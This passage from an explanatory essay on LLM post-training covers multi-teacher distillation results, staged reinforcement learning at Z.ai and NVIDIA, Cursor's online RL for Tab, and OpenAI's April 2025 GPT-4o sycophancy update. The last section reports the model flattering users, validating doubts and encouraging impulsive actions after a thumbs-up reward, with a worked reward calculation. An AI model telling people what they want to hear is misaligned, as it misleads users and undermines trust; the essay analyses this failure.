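| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 1.32 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 1.12 |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 1.19 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom tasks | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 0.88 |
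| IFBench (instruction following) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 0.84 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 0.32 |

The student beat its teachers on five tests. It fell short by 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified (four tasks out of 500) and by 2.2 points on IFBench. The only serious shortfall was on BrowseComp, where the student kept less than a third of the teacher's gain. Xiaomi nevertheless writes in the technical report that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain.

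The BrowseComp teacher was the only one of the eight trained by supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. It may have learned ways of searching that the student rarely tries, so the student rarely gets feedback on them. One test isn't enough to establish this explanation, but the explanation fits the earlier finding that students learn poorly from teachers whose behaviour is very different from their own.

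Ma and colleagues included only teachers trained by reinforcement learning, so BrowseComp isn't in their table. On their seven tests, the student's total improvement was 1.01 times the teachers'. Adding BrowseComp lowers the figure to 0.89. Their rule for choosing tests is reasonable, but someone who read only their paper would think the largest loss was 2.2 points.

The technical report also lists five tests on which no teacher beat the starting student. During distillation, the creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, the score on a set of hard chat prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1, and the other three scores changed by less than a point. The loss in creative writing is visible only because Xiaomi tested abilities it wasn't trying to transfer.

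### Repairing earlier stages

Some developers use distillation to repair damage from training in stages. The Chinese developer Z.ai trained GLM-5 with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation, in that order. *GLM-5* (2026) says that pursuing these goals one after another can gradually erode earlier abilities. Z.ai therefore saved the model at the end of earlier stages and used the saved versions as teachers in a final stage.

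This is a form of replay. The prompts come from the teachers' reinforcement learning data, but the saved models provide the feedback, so no one has to grade the answers again. The model made only one attempt at each prompt in this final stage, whereas during reinforcement learning on reasoning it made 32 so that the algorithm could compare them. The researchers don't give scores from before and after the final stage, so there is no public measurement of the erosion or the recovery.

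In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA describes training a model with 30 billion weights in a series of reinforcement learning stages, ordered to limit interference between them. Training on instruction following made the model's answers less appealing to human judges, while later training on human preferences barely affected instruction following. NVIDIA therefore put instruction following first, so that the preference training could repair the harm.

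The order worked partly because NVIDIA had adjusted the later stage. When NVIDIA trained on human preferences both with and without written-out reasoning, instruction following got so much worse that the model could not fully regain what it had learned earlier. NVIDIA then used only answers with reasoning and added a penalty for diverging from the earlier model. It warns that no single order suits every model. It used a different order for the previous Nemotron-Cascade and changed it after improving the fine-tuning data and adding more complex tasks.

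Careful ordering of the stages did not prevent all the losses. Some stages shortened the model's reasoning, which could make it worse at mathematics. Partway through the series, NVIDIA distilled three teachers into the model to recover lost abilities. The mathematics teacher was the model before any reinforcement learning. The second teacher had trained on human preferences, and the third had been through the instruction-following and mixed-domain stages.

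Distillation raised the student's score on a set of hard chat prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while training directly on human preferences reached 80.7 after 160 steps. But this comparison leaves out the training that the teacher needed. NVIDIA then ran reinforcement learning in four more areas: human preferences, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering. Any of these could have caused new losses, and NVIDIA did not run a second round of distillation to repair them.

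Distillation can also lower performance on some tasks if it runs too long. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA distilled the Super model in two stages. Benchmark scores improved at different rates, and some peaked within a few steps and then declined, so no single stopping point could give the best result on every task. A compromise may be harder to find for a thousand jobs than for five benchmarks, because the best stopping points may be spread over the whole run.

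### Domains that developers still mix

Some of these pipelines still train on several tasks jointly. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools at the same time, in roughly equal shares, and saw stable and significant gains in all four. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on all its reinforcement learning environments simultaneously. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it added distillation from several teachers so that it no longer relied only on consecutive stages of reinforcement learning. The newer Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had no such distillation stage.

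GLM-5's four domains are closely related, and the controlled comparisons found that mathematics, science and code often help each other. Nemotron-Cascade 2 used a more varied mixture of 55 per cent science questions, 30 per cent tool use and 15 per cent answers in a required format. NVIDIA saw no decline on any benchmark during about 70 steps of this training. It grouped these tasks partly because their answers were similar in length and took about the same time to grade, so slow tasks didn't delay fast ones.

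Long documents were an exception. When NVIDIA added other domains to the long-document stage, performance fell on unrelated benchmarks, so it trained that stage on long documents alone. One would expect the opposite from replay, where adding other tasks protects performance on them. NVIDIA doesn't explain the result, and the particular mixture may have been poor.

Z.ai and NVIDIA compare the mixed model with the same model before the stage, but not with specialists, so a gain in every domain doesn't rule out negative transfer. Xiaomi's tables are more informative because they include the specialist teachers' scores.

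### Updates from one kind of work

The systems described so far learned from tasks that developers had prepared. A collective would also learn from its own work, as the Tab model in the code editor Cursor does. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on users' reactions.

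In Cursor's example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it suggests nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to stay silent when p is below 25 per cent. Releasing a new version and collecting enough reactions for the next update takes one and a half to two hours. The data therefore comes from a recent version of the model, which the experiments on forgetting suggest is much safer than training on old records.

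The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303. Nearly all the benefit is that users see about 200 fewer bad suggestions. That is useful, but learning to avoid bad suggestions is a small gain compared with learning a new skill.

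The task is also very narrow, since every user wants the same thing from the model and one reward covers them all. Programmers have different habits, but many of these show in the code on the screen, which gives the model a cue. Cursor's figures are averages over all its users, so they can't show whether people with unusual code got worse suggestions, as some Reddit users did from their shared model.

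### The sycophancy update

A model that does many kinds of work is harder to update from users' reactions, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT in April 2025. The company's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

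The new model looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the checks before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update on 25 April, and the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

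In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The company believes that they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding the behaviour in check. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering answer −1 and the new signals give it +2. If the new signals make up a share s of the total reward, flattery earns

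−(1 − s) + 2s = 3s − 1

Two changes that each add 0.2 to s are harmless on their own, because flattery then earns −0.4. Together they raise s to 0.4, so flattery earns +0.2 and training makes it more common.

OpenAI did not publish results for each change separately and for the combination, so the explanation is a plausible guess. The thumbs signal alone might have caused most of the problem. The changes were also new rewards and data for one model, not lessons from separate copies. But a developer who pools lessons from many copies could make the same mistake by testing each lesson alone and never testing the combination for side effects.

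A test of the pooled model also needs judges who don't share the bias of the training signal. People who reward flattery with a thumbs-up will probably prefer a flattering model in a trial too, so the trial could not be an independent check. The expert testers did notice something, and OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to them.
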